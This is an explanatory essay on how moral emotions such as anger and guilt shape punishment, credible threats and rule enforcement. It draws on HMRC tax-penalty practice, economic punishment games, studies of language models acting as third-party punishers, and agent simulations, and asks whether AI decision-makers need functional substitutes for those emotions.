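# What moral emotions do in human judgment, and whether AI decision-makers need substitutes for them

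## What moral emotions are and how they are studied

Moral emotions are emotions about right and wrong conduct, such as resentment, indignation, guilt and compassion. Psychologists, philosophers and economists argue that these emotions move people to punish wrongdoers, make threats and promises more credible, lead offenders to apologise, and guide judgment in cases that a rule fits badly. Government officials do much of the same work when they apply rules to people and penalise those who break them. Computers already do part of the officials' job, and AI systems could do more of it. If the job depends on moral emotions, such systems would need substitutes for them.

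British tax law provides an example. A woman who must file her tax return by 31 January goes into hospital unexpectedly in the last week of January. She files in March, after a notice of a £100 penalty has arrived. *Reasonable excuses*, a guidance page from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, lists an unexpected hospital stay among the things that may excuse her, provided that it prevented her from dealing with her tax affairs. Not getting a reminder does not count, and neither does finding the online system too difficult. Taxation's *Illness is a reasonable excuse* (2015) reports a tribunal case, Barr Brothers, in which an employer's return was about six months late because the person responsible for it was in hospital with life-threatening complications after surgery.

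The official who handles her case is instructed to apply a four-step test, which comes from a 2018 tribunal decision and is set out in *CH160900*, a page of HMRC's internal manual. The official first establishes which facts the taxpayer relies on, and second decides which of them are more probably true than not. The third step is to decide whether her conduct was objectively reasonable for her in those circumstances. The fourth is to check whether she put things right without unreasonable delay once the excuse had ended.

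The steps don't mention feelings, but a human official would probably have several. If the file shows two earlier late returns, the official may feel indignant on behalf of everyone who files on time and read the hospital letter with suspicion. If the letter describes a frightening illness, sympathy may incline the official to accept it without asking when she went home. If the official refuses the excuse and later learns that she was unconscious for most of February, guilt may lead the official to reopen the file. These feelings help in some places and do damage in others. Sympathy, for example, could easily lead the official to skip the fourth step.

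The £100 notice probably involved no feeling. In *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), a Court of Appeal case about penalties for a late tax return, HMRC gave evidence that its system had raised the largest penalty automatically. A 2020 statute allows HMRC to do by computer anything that a tax officer may do, but the judges expressly left open whether it would also allow a process with no human involvement.

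### What each emotion is about

Resentment, indignation and guilt are easiest to tell apart by who did the wrong and who suffered it. Resentment is anger at a wrong against oneself, and indignation is anger at a wrong against someone else. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the British philosopher Strawson described indignation as resentment "on behalf of another, where one's own interest and dignity are not involved". Guilt is distress at a wrong of one's own, and it pushes people to confess and make repairs. Strawson counted all three among the "reactive attitudes", the feelings by which people treat one another as responsible. He doubted that anyone could have one of them in full and no trace of the others. He wrote that a person who resented every slight to himself but never felt indignation for anyone else would be a kind of "moral solipsist".

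Compassion, by contrast, responds to suffering whether or not anyone did wrong. People can feel it for an earthquake victim or for an offender on trial. It also differs from empathy, though everyday speech confuses the two. Empathy is feeling what another person feels, even joy or boredom, while compassion (or sympathy, in its ordinary sense) is concern for someone who is suffering, with a wish to help. Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, point out that a sadist may understand perfectly well how the victim feels, and that a passer-by may recognise a homeless man's need and still walk on. A person's or machine's skill at recognising distress is therefore poor evidence of concern about it.

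The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gives a broader definition in *The Moral Emotions* (2003). He considers an emotion more moral the more easily it is set off by events in which the person has no stake, and the more it pushes people to act for the good of others or of the social order. Gratitude, disgust and the uplift people feel on hearing of a generous act all qualify to some extent. Haidt contrasts people with *Homo economicus*, an imagined creature who cares only about her own welfare. She would dislike losing her wallet, but she would retaliate against the thief only if doing so benefited her, and she would feel nothing about a stranger's loss. Haidt counts the feelings that people have beyond hers as the moral part of their emotional life.

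Resentment fits this scheme poorly because the victim is oneself. It is moral, and differs from the frustration of a toddler or a rat, because it involves a judgment that someone had no right to act as they did. People seem to make that judgment when they are angry. Haidt cites questionnaires that the psychologist Stanley Hall collected from more than 2,000 people in 1898, in which even stories of simple frustration generally included the complaint that another person had acted without justification. One woman of twenty wrote, "Injustice is the worst and its effects last longest". In a large cross-cultural study of 1997, people who described angry episodes rated them higher for unfairness and immorality than for obstructing their goals. Both findings rest on what people chose to remember and report, and angry people have good reason to remember being in the right. The findings are therefore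 better evidence of how people understand their anger than of what caused it.

### The parts of an emotion

An emotion has several parts that usually occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. She appraises the bear as dangerous, her heart rate and blood pressure rise, and she has an unpleasant feeling. Her jaw drops and her eyes widen, she is inclined to flee, and her attention fixes on the bear. The indignant tax official has a milder reaction with the same parts. The official appraises the person as having ignored a deadline that others met, has some bodily arousal and a feeling of indignation, wants to refuse the excuse, perhaps writes a curt letter, and keeps looking back at the earlier late returns.

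Anger involves a feeling, an evaluation and a motivation to act, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about which of these makes it an emotion. Some hold that it is the feeling. William James, the best-known modern defender of this view, held that fear is just the awareness of one's own bodily changes. Others hold that it is the evaluation, and a third group that it is the motivation. On the first view, a machine that feels nothing cannot be angry, whatever it does, but on the third it might be.

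A serious objection to identifying emotion with feeling alone is that people give reasons for their anger and criticise one another's, whereas nobody justifies the taste of chocolate. To be angry at someone is to see them as having done something offensive, so anger can be mistaken. This is why excuses can dispel anger. Strawson observed that pleas such as "He couldn't help it" show that the injury did not come from ill will or disregard, so resentment is no longer justified. An official who stays indignant at the woman in hospital is mistaken about her. In principle, a system could track whether someone showed disregard for the rule without having any anger to correct.

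Some machines already have one or two of the parts of an emotion. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes iCub robots that move more cautiously as their batteries run down. This involves a kind of appraisal and a push to act, but there is no evidence that the robots feel anything. The survey also describes a robot that apologised and displayed emotion during an assembly task. People found it more personable than a neutral version but took considerably longer to finish the task. That robot showed the expressive part of emotion, which observers notice first but which may be the least informative about the other parts.

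Borotschnig (2025), in *Emotions in Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that emotional function and consciousness are separable in principle. On this account, emotions evolved as shortcuts for sizing up a situation and choosing an action when there is no time to think it through, and a fairly simple program could use the same shortcuts without experiencing anything. Borotschnig calls such a system an "affective zombie". The proposal is a thought experiment, which Borotschnig presents as speculative. It makes the separation conceivable but does not show that anyone has achieved it.

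Three terms help distinguish these possibilities. A functional substitute is anything that does the job an emotion does in people, whether or not it is felt, and it may be part of the AI system or of the institution around it. For example, a right of appeal can get a wrongly decided file reopened even when no official feels guilty. A functional emotion, which is a narrower category, is a pattern of behaviour like that of a person with an emotion, produced by an internal representation of that emotion. The term does not imply that anything is felt. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Nicole Rust, in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, compares the functional sense of "emotion" to the word "memory". People say a laptop has memory because it stores and retrieves information, without supposing that it reminisces.

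The idea of a functional emotion comes from research on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of mostly human writing. A frustrated customer writes differently from a contented one, so representing people's emotions probably helps the model to predict text. Developers then train it further to play a helpful assistant, and it uses what it has learned about people to fill out the role. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) give this explanation of why Claude expresses enthusiasm or concern. They also located "emotion vectors", directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to particular emotion concepts and influence what it does. They stress that none of this implies that the model feels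 anything.

### Three games

Questionnaires record what people say about their feelings. Economists use games with real money to measure how much people will pay to act on those feelings, and three of these games recur in research on punishment.

In the ultimatum game, one player receives a sum, say £10, and proposes how to divide it with a stranger. If the stranger accepts, both take their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. Suppose the proposer offers £2. *Homo economicus* would accept, since £2 is better than nothing. A person who refuses gives up £2 to deprive the proposer of £8. This is costly punishment, which means accepting a loss to reduce the payoff of someone who broke a norm. Here the punisher is also the victim, so the emotion is resentment.

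The public goods game is played in a group, for example by four players who each have 20 tokens and may put any number of them into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token contributed returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it but 1.6 to the group as a whole. If all four give everything, each ends with 32 tokens. If one keeps his 20 while the others give theirs, the pot of 60 becomes 96 and each player receives 24, so the three contributors end with 24 each and the free rider with 44.

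Many versions add a second stage, in which players may pay to punish others. If each token spent removes three from the target and the three contributors spend two tokens each, they drop to 22 each and the free-rider falls from 44 to 26, which is less than the 32 he would have had by contributing. According to Jensen and colleagues, contributions decline quickly over repeated rounds without punishment, and the option to punish can keep them high.

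In the third-party punishment game, the punisher is an observer who has not been harmed. One player has 100 points and may give some to a second player, who has none. The observer has 50 points and may spend them to punish the first player at the same rate of three to one. If the first player gives nothing and the observer spends 10 points, the first player ends with 70, the second with 0 and the observer with 40. Because the observer gives up points over a matter that did not affect her, this game isolates indignation better than the other two games.

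All three games record choices, and a choice can have more than one motive. Someone who refuses £2 may be angry or may dislike unequal shares. If the same people will meet again, one may punish another to get better treatment next time. Experimenters therefore often keep the players anonymous, have them play only once, or ask them what they felt. A language model can also play these games in text, but its "costly" punishment involves no sacrifice unless it can exchange its points for something that matters to it.

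### The work of governing, and three claims about it

A game involves one decision, but governing people fairly involves at least five tasks, all of which arise with the late tax return. One is applying rules, which here means deciding whether a return is late by the same standard for everyone. Another is penalising people who break the rules, so that filing late costs them something. Mr Marano's penalties began at £100, and a later notice added £574,422.

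The authority must also keep its commitments. A threat of penalties does little if taxpayers expect HMRC to drop any case that costs more to pursue than it brings in. HMRC must likewise honour the assurance, in the official notes to the *Finance Act 2009* (2009), that no penalty can be charged where there is a reasonable excuse. The Act also gives officials discretion to reduce even the minimum penalty where they "think it right because of special circumstances", wording that leaves nearly everything to their judgment. Finally, someone has to answer for the decision. HMRC requires officials who are inclined to reject an excuse to tell the person, hear any further argument, and explain the rights of review and appeal.

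People who say that an AI system needs emotions for such work may mean any of three things. They may mean that somebody or something must do the work, such as noticing that the hospital case is special. They may mean that only an emotion can do it, so no checklist or appeal procedure could replace sympathy. Or they may mean that the emotion must be felt, so even a system that behaved exactly like a sympathetic official would fall short. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and evidence for a weaker claim does not support a stronger one. The dispute that Li and colleagues survey, over whether AI should have emotions, mixes these claims together. The slow, apologetic robot is evidence against one way of displaying emotion, but not against the idea that a machine that judges people needs some equivalent of sympathy.

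Research on human beings is good at testing the weakest claim but much worse at separating the other two, because in people the appraisal, the urge and the feeling normally occur together. If people who feel little guilt seldom make amends, for example, the missing feeling may be the reason, or they may never have judged their conduct wrong. Language models might offer a way around this problem, because they may have some of the functions without the feeling. Rust's essay in The Transmitter concludes from the work on Claude that something like emotions can exist without feelings, because there is no evidence that Claude has feelings. But that argument requires evidence that Claude has no feelings, which is stronger than a lack of evidence that it has them.

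## How anger at unfairness leads people and language models to punish

Anger can keep a group cooperating even when nobody in it gains anything by punishing. The usual explanation is that people get angry when they see someone break a norm, more so the worse the breach, and punish the offender even at a loss to themselves. Others expect this, so they cooperate. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, illustrate the idea with petrol queues in the United States during the 1979 oil crisis. Drivers who pushed in got into fistfights, and one was shot dead. A driver who fought a queue-jumper would probably never meet him again, so he was unlikely to be fighting for better treatment next time.

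### From a breach to cooperation

The two economists tested this explanation in Zurich in 1996, with 112 students playing the public goods game in anonymous groups of four. As in the game described earlier, each player received 20 tokens, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. In half the rounds, players saw what each of the others had contributed and could assign them punishment points. Each point removed a tenth of the target's income for that round. The first two points cost the punisher one token each, but further points on the same target cost progressively more, and assigning all ten cost 30 tokens.

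In the earlier example, a lone free rider had 44 tokens before any punishment. If each of the three contributors spends one token on a punishment point, he loses three-tenths of that and ends with 30.8, slightly less than the 32 he would have had by contributing, so free riding becomes unprofitable. But each contributor keeps more by not punishing, and if they will never meet the free rider again, none of them gets the money back. Players who cared only about their own earnings would therefore never punish and, knowing this about one another, would contribute nothing.

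The students did punish. Some groups stayed together for ten rounds, while the experimenters reshuffled others after every round. Their average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Reshuffled groups, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

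In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of players gave everything in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same people gave nothing in the last round without it. Contributions also jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment, before anyone had used it. That jump is good evidence for the last step of the explanation, that people expect punishment and act accordingly. In two further sessions, no two players met more than once, and the results were much the same as in the reshuffled groups.

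Players punished others more the further their contributions fell below the others' average. In the stable groups, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than that average received 6.8 punishment points on average and so lost about two-thirds of their income. Each token of shortfall added about 0.42 points in the stable groups and 0.24 in the reshuffled ones. A player who holds back a token gains 0.6 tokens, but at the players' average incomes, the extra points reduced his income by roughly 1.3 tokens in a stable group and only about 0.65 in a reshuffled one. Holding back therefore left a player clearly worse off in a stable group but only slightly worse off in a reshuffled one, which may partly explain why the stable groups contributed so much more.

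Because punishment was expensive, groups that could punish earned about 40% less in the first round than groups that could not. Groups that kept the same members were ahead by the fourth round and reshuffled groups only by the ninth, when the threat of punishment had made most actual punishment unnecessary.

The evidence about anger itself was much thinner, because it came from people who were not deciding whether to punish. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 other people, who had not played, to imagine meeting a group member who had contributed 2 tokens. Their median anger rating was 6 on a seven-point scale if the rest of the group had contributed 14 to 18 tokens, and 4 if the rest had contributed 3 to 7. So anger rose with the shortfall, as punishment did. People who imagined being the free rider expected at least as much anger from the others.

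### Whether anger is the cause

Later researchers measured anger and punishment in the same people. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues summarise this work in *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* (2023). People who pay to punish often report anger and show bodily signs of arousal. They also punish more when an experimenter has made them angry. In one of the summarised studies, Seip and colleagues found that anger at the unfairness, rather than the mere perception of it, triggered punishment.

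Experiments that induce anger are the best evidence that anger causes people to punish, because the experimenter decides who gets angry. They show that making people angrier makes them punish more, but not how much people would still punish if nobody were angry.

Most of the games also let an observer respond only by punishing, so someone who mainly pities the victim may punish the offender for lack of another option. In *Altruistic punishment is connected to trait anger, not trait altruism* (Rodrigues, Nagowski and colleagues, 2018), 57 participants watched one player divide 8 cents with another. In the last part of the experiment, they could pay to punish the divider, to compensate the person who received the smaller share, or to do both. They spent 39% of the available money on compensation and 28% on punishment.

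The participants had also filled in questionnaires about how easily they get angry and how much they help others for the others' sake. When both options were available, more altruistic people spent more on compensation and more anger-prone people spent more on punishment. The result for anger is tentative because it fell short of the usual standard of significance in one of two analyses (p = 0.08), and a second anger questionnaire in the same study barely correlated with punishment.

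If people punish because they are angry, another outlet for the anger might reduce punishment. People may punish to relieve their own feelings, in which case a private outlet should also work. Or they may punish to show the offender what they think of him, in which case only a message that reaches him would help. Earlier studies had given some support to both ideas.

Philippsen and colleagues compared them in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do better by cheating but both do worse if both cheat. Each player could invest 30 cents in a joint venture, which added a third to whatever the two put in and split the total equally. A player who invested alone lost 10 cents while the partner gained 20. The player could then pay to remove ten times as much from the partner's account. The participants did not know that their partners were computer programs.

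In the first experiment, half of the 203 participants rated their feelings, believing that their partner would see the ratings. They punished cheating partners somewhat less than the other half did. The second experiment split 1,681 people into three groups. One group sent their partner an emoji, another chose an emoji that nobody else would see, and the third did neither. Only sending the emoji reduced punishment, so relief alone does not explain the effect. The group that chose an emoji privately also cooperated less and became more likely to punish partners regardless of what those partners had done.

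People therefore seem to punish partly to communicate. But the reduction was small in both experiments, and Philippsen and colleagues conclude that communicating emotion does not come close to replacing punishment. Anger may not have been very common, since participants whose partner had cheated chose the neutral emoji most often (25%) and the angry one slightly less often (20%).

A public body could send such a message more cheaply than it could impose a penalty. For example, it could send late filers a letter saying they have let down everyone who filed on time. But the experiments measured only how much people wanted to punish, so they are no evidence that a letter would deter offenders as well as a fine.

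### Other motives for punishing

Economists often call this behaviour "altruistic punishment", because a stranger may benefit from it later. In the pattern Elster (2005) describes, A punishes B for cheating, and B then behaves better in a later game with someone else. That third person gains, but A may not have been trying to help them.

If punishing were a way of cooperating, we would expect people who never cooperate not to punish. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, tested this by first sorting participants by how much they would contribute for each amount others might give. About half gave more when others gave more, and about a quarter gave nothing whatever others did. Everyone then played a public goods game once, with or without punishment.

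The free riders punished as much as the cooperators. Among those who met someone who had contributed less than they had, 57% of the free riders and 44% of the cooperators paid to punish, but only 46 people were in this position and the difference is not significant. Both types reported similar anger, which rose with the size of the shortfall. Weber and colleagues point out that it does not matter who punishes as long as free riders face enough punishment to change their behaviour. This suggests that an effective enforcer, human or machine, need not be disposed to cooperate.

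Some punishment looks like rivalry. In *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017) had 453 residents of the Tokyo suburbs play the ultimatum game, the third-party punishment game and seven other games that measured how well they treated others. The 144 people who both refused unfair offers to themselves and paid to punish unfairness to others were about a third of a standard deviation kinder than average in the other seven games. The 119 who refused unfair offers to themselves but paid nothing to punish unfairness to others were about a third of a standard deviation less kind than average.

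Yamagishi and colleagues call the 119 people spiteful, and argue that they refuse unfair offers to stop the other player from getting ahead. These people said they would feel satisfied exploiting a cooperative partner to a greater degree than the first group did, which supports that argument. But their choices in the two punishment games would also fit what Strawson called a moral solipsist, someone who resents wrongs to himself but feels no indignation for others. If the study had used only the ultimatum game, the two groups would have looked the same.

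Exceptional kindness doesn't seem to increase punishment either. *Is costly punishment altruistic?* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues, 2016) compared 16 people who had each given a kidney to a stranger with 28 others. Both groups refused unfair offers in the ultimatum game at about the same rate, though with so few donors the study could easily have missed a modest difference. How often people said they did conventional good deeds, such as holding doors open, did predict refusals of moderately unfair offers. Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues take this to mean that refusing is more closely connected with sensitivity to social norms than with concern for others.

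They also cite experiments in which people usually refuse an unfair offer even though refusing does not hurt the proposer and he never learns of it. Because refusal cannot deter him or send him a message, it probably expresses the refuser's own anger or self-respect. This fits poorly with the evidence from the emoji experiment that punishment is directed at the other person.

People sometimes punish others who have done nothing unfair. According to Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues, people in some societies refuse offers that are too generous as well as offers that are too stingy. Some of the Zurich students punished players who had contributed more than average. Possible reasons from a questionnaire included mistakes, a wish to earn more than others, and revenge. Players could not see who had punished them, so a punished free rider might retaliate against cooperators, who were the most likely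 to have done it. Anger at being punished can therefore lead people to punish the cooperators whom punishment should protect. Giving the power to punish to an official body instead of the players would remove this particular risk.

### Language models as angry observers

Researchers have also put language models in the observer's role. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 model "agents" with 1,159 Chinese-speaking adults over 796,100 decisions. The agents came from only four models: GPT-3.5 and o3-mini from OpenAI, and V3 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers ran each model 1,017 times, each time with a prompt describing one of the human participants by age, gender and scores on five psychological questionnaires. Both o3-mini and R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

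In each round, two players had jointly earned 30 points, and one proposed a split ranging from 15:15 to 20:10 in the proposer's favour. The observer had 10 points and could reduce the proposer's earnings to zero for a price that varied from 0 to 9 points, but she could not choose a smaller penalty. The other player's share stayed the same. Before and after deciding, the observer rated the pleasantness and intensity of her feelings on scales from −100 to 100.

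People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishing became more expensive. The models punished much more often overall. The odds that o3-mini would punish were about 12 times the human odds, and for R1 they were about 45 times. The models' rate of punishment rose sharply between a 15:15 split and a 16:14 split, then stayed high and roughly level up to 20:10. Cost generally affected their decisions less than it affected people's, and GPT-3.5 was more likely to punish when it cost more.

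Less pleasant reported feelings about unfair splits were associated with more punishment, and the association was stronger in three of the four models than in people. After controlling for cost, the correlation between pleasant feelings and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for R1 and −0.44 for V3, compared with −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5. The same three models also reported a larger improvement in their feelings after punishing than people did. GPT-3.5 did not, and it reported negative feelings even about fair splits.

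Liu and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict each decision and measured how much each factor contributed to its predictions. For people, cost accounted for 31% and the pleasantness of their feelings for 21%. For o3-mini, the pleasantness of feelings accounted for 43%. Cost accounted for between 11% and 28% for the four language models, less than for people. As punishment became more expensive, feelings had less influence on people's decisions but more on the reasoning models' decisions.

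The models had no use for the points, so it is not surprising that the cost of punishing didn't affect their decisions. People had little at stake too, since a point was worth 0.01 yuan and even the most expensive punishment cost less than a tenth of a yuan. They still punished less as the cost rose, perhaps because they treated the points as if they mattered.

Correlations like these cannot show that a feeling produced the decision, so Liu and colleagues also ran the game without asking about feelings. People and all four models punished more when asked to report feelings. The increase was larger in three models than in people, and about the same in o3-mini as in people. Liu and colleagues describe this as the first causal evidence that language models use emotion in moral decisions, and argue that it rules out an association merely inherited from the training text.

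That conclusion goes too far, because asking a model how it feels about an unfair split, and having it write down a strongly negative number, changes the text it bases its decision on. In human writing, people who say they are angry often retaliate. A model that had learned this pattern would punish more after answering the question, whether or not anything inside it resembled anger beforehand. The descriptions of the human participants may also have increased punishment, because they included scores for emotional reactivity and sensitivity to injustice.

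People in the study reported their feelings by clicking on a grid, and any task of that kind might have made them punish more. To test this, a separate group of 66 people solved simple sums and clicked on the answers in an identical grid. This did not change how much they punished. The models did not do the arithmetic task, so the study cannot rule out this explanation for them.

Even with that control, it would be hard to tell whether the model was responding to an emotional state or to the emotion rating in its text. A better test would ask the model to rate how unfair the split was, or how another observer would feel about it. If those questions increased punishment as much as asking about the model's own feelings, those feelings would not be needed to explain the result. Researchers could also collect the rating in a separate conversation, so that it never appeared in the text that led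 to the decision. Liu and colleagues suggest looking inside the models for activity related to emotion. Emotion vectors, which Sofroniew and colleagues have located in Claude, would allow a more direct test.

The human evidence about self-reports is more mixed than the study suggests. In the emoji experiment, people who recorded their feelings privately became more likely to punish their partner regardless of what the partner had done, and the increase was no larger when the partner had exploited them. Asking people about their feelings may make them harsher overall without making them more sensitive to unfairness.

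The effect of the question matters to anyone using a language model to decide penalties, whichever explanation is right. Asking the model how it felt about a late tax return could lead to a harsher decision on the same facts. Two departments with the same rules and model could treat taxpayers differently because of one sentence in their prompts.

All four models are old by late 2026. The newest came out in May 2025, and developers have released several generations since. The study also gives a reason to expect newer models to behave differently, because its two reasoning models were more sensitive to cost than V3 and GPT-3.5, and their overall pattern was closer to the human one. The exact figures are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the weakness in the self-report test would affect a study of newer models in the same way.

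### One small breach under two rules

A player who keeps 16 of the 30 points and gives away 14 has taken one more than his equal share of 15. The observer must give up nine of their ten points to punish him.

Under a threshold rule like the one the models seemed to follow, any unequal split leads to punishment, even when the proposer keeps 16 points and gives the other player 14. The observer gives up nine of their ten points to take away all 16 of the proposer's. This cuts the three players' combined total from 40 points to 15 because the proposer took one point more than an equal share, and the other player still has only 14.

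A proportionate schedule would set the penalty by the size of the excess. Suppose it takes two points for every point above an equal share. A proposer who kept 16 points would end with 14, and one who kept 20 would end with 10. Both would have done better with the 15 points of an equal split, provided the authority catches everyone. The game did not allow partial penalties, so a proportionate observer could only limit how much she would pay to punish. If her limit were one point for each excess point, she would not pay nine points to punish a 16:14 split, but she would pay up to five to punish a 20:10 split.

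The threshold rule works well only when punishment is nearly certain. If proposers know that they will lose everything for even the smallest inequality, none will try it, and the observer will never have to pay to punish. But if only one unequal split in five is punished, a proposer who keeps 16 points can expect 12.8 on average, which is less than the 15 he would get from an equal split, while one who keeps 20 can expect 16. The rule then deters small offences but not serious ones, because an offender who is punished loses everything either way and might as well take more. A proposer who miscounts by one point can also lose everything.

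A proportionate schedule of penalties would not solve the problem of detection. If the authority catches one offender in five, the penalty must be more than five points for each excess point to deter unfair splits. A 20:10 split gives the proposer five excess points, so the penalty would have to be more than 25 points. The proposer has only 20, so the authority would have to catch more people.

### Sanctions that do not depend on anger

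In the stable groups, the Zurich students' separate decisions added up to a graduated schedule of their own, roughly 0.4 points for each token of shortfall, though nobody had designed it. A legislature can write down a schedule like this and have officials or computers apply it. HMRC already penalizes late returns automatically, without anyone being angry.

Such a schedule would probably still work if nobody felt anything. The students punished for free riding saw only the total number of points against them, not who had assigned the points or how those people felt, and most still raised their contributions. In the stable groups, 89% of the students who were punished after contributing less than the full amount gave more in the next round. Anger may have made other students willing to pay to punish them. An institution can rely on a budget and a legal duty instead, although people also have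 to believe that it will carry out its threats.

A penalty schedule based only on amounts ignores why a person fell short. Anger depends partly on that reason, so a good excuse can remove it. In the public goods game, every player had the same 20 tokens and illness could not keep anyone from contributing, so a low contribution was almost always a choice. But a tax return can be six weeks late because the taxpayer was in hospital. The law has to provide separately for excuses that an angry but fair-minded person might have recognised without a rule.

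*Noe* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2021) describes Gavel, a software framework that chooses sanctions according to context and does not use emotions. The paper's own system, also called Noe, instead gives simulated agents a simple equivalent of anger and shame.

The 400 Noe agents share one norm, which is to queue for the grocery store. Each agent loses a point of health at every step and dies if its health reaches zero. The store serves eight agents at a time, so an agent can eat sooner by pushing in, but this delays the others. Emotions in Noe are just numbers. An agent that sees someone push in directs a negative number at the offender, and this triggers another negative number in the offender, which stands for shame or guilt. The numbers fade after two steps. When an agent decides whether to push in, the program estimates the results of each choice, and the emotions of nearby agents amplify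 the estimate.

Tzeng and colleagues compared this society with three others. In one, agents always obeyed the norm. In another, they pushed in whenever they could not get food. In the third, agents rewarded or penalised one another and learned from experience, but had no emotions. Averaged over ten runs, the results were:

| Society | Followed the norm | Deaths | Average wait, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
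| Always obedient | always | 55.3 | 8.95 |
| No enforcement | 22% | 81.6 | 5.45 |
| Sanctions without emotions | 88% | 169.3 | 2.55 |
| Noe | 99% | 54.0 | 8.95 |

Noe agents settled into queueing after about 100 steps, while the agents with sanctions alone took about 1,500. During that time, those who had learned to queue lost their places to those who had not, and many starved. The short waits in that society are not a sign of success, since they presumably occurred because so many customers had died.

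It is unclear whether the emotions explain why so many more Noe agents survived. Noe agents also considered what would happen if they obeyed or broke the norm, including the risk of death, whereas the agents with sanctions alone did not. That foresight could explain the difference instead. A version with foresight and no emotions would help to settle this, but it was not among the four.

The obedient society also weakens the case for giving machines emotions, because its agents had none and did almost exactly as well as the Noe agents. A designer who controls every agent can program them all to queue. Artificial anger could be more useful where some agents are free to disobey, as people are, but the simulation generously assumes that all Noe agents display their true emotions and read one another's correctly. None of them can feign anger to intimidate a rival or shame to escape a penalty.

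## How emotions make threats and promises believable

The Zurich students contributed more as soon as punishment became possible, because they expected one another to punish. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank argued in the late 1980s that anger and guilt are useful because they create such expectations. If people know that someone is prone to anger, they will believe threats from her that they would not believe from a more calculating person. If they know that she is prone to guilt, they will believe her promises.

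### The kidnapper's problem

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise to say nothing, and both would be better off if he could bind himself to that promise. But the kidnapper knows that the prisoner will have no reason to keep it once he is free. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could confess to an act that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has none to confess, commit one in front of the kidnapper. The prisoner would then have his own reason to stay silent.

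A commitment problem arises when a threat or promise would help, but nobody believes it because carrying it out would later be against the person's interest. For example, HMRC's threat to pursue unpaid tax can fail if taxpayers expect it to drop cases that would cost too much to pursue.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action, so that going back on it is impossible or carries a penalty. The commitment is credible if others believe one will follow through. A prisoner who would never inform on anyone is committed to silence, but his commitment isn't credible if his kidnapper doesn't know this about him.

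Courts solve many of these problems. Schelling points out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow, because the lender would have only its promise to repay. People who deal with one another without courts need another guarantee.

### A temper as a guarantee

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, uses the example of blushing. A blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as a blusher can be a great advantage where a deal requires trust. Hirshleifer's paper of the same year, *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, has the central idea in its title. Frank developed it in a 1988 book, which Collins (2012) summarises in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*. Guilt keeps people from cheating when they would gain by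 it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by doing so. Others who know this are more willing to trade with them and less willing to cheat them.

The ultimatum game can put numbers on this. In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published a formula for the dislike of unequal shares, and it can stand in for the responder's anger. If the proposer offers x out of 10, he keeps 10 − x, which is 10 − 2x more than the responder gets. She values the offer at

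x − α(10 − 2x)

where α (alpha) measures how much she minds having less than he does. Refusing is worth zero to her. She therefore refuses any offer for which the formula gives a negative number, and the lowest offer she will accept is

10α / (1 + 2α)

A pure calculator has an α of 0 and accepts any offer. Someone with an α of 0.5 refuses any offer below 2.5. She would refuse an offer of 2, for example, because 2 − 0.5 × 6 is −1.

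A proposer who knows that the responder's α is 0.5 will offer her 2.5, whereas he could offer a purely self-interested responder almost nothing. Her temper gains her about 2.5, and she never has to act on it. The gain is only in money, since she is no happier accepting 2.5 than rejecting it. Hirshleifer (1993), in *The Affections and the Passions*, argues that an emotion can survive in competition with cool self-interest only if it brings such material gains, not just a good feeling.

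The advantage of a hot temper depends on how well the proposer can detect it. Suppose he offers 2.5 to anyone he thinks is hot-tempered and 1 to everyone else. If he always guesses right, hot-tempered responders get 2.5 and calculators get 1. If he guesses at random, hot-tempered responders average only 1.25, because they refuse the offers of 1, while calculators average 1.75. He has to be right 62.5% of the time for hot-tempered responders to do as well as calculators.

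Hot-tempered people can still help others when proposers can't tell who they are. If more than one responder in six would refuse an offer of 1, the proposer does better by offering everybody 2.5. Calculators, who would have accepted 1, then also get the higher offer, without giving up money to refuse a low one.

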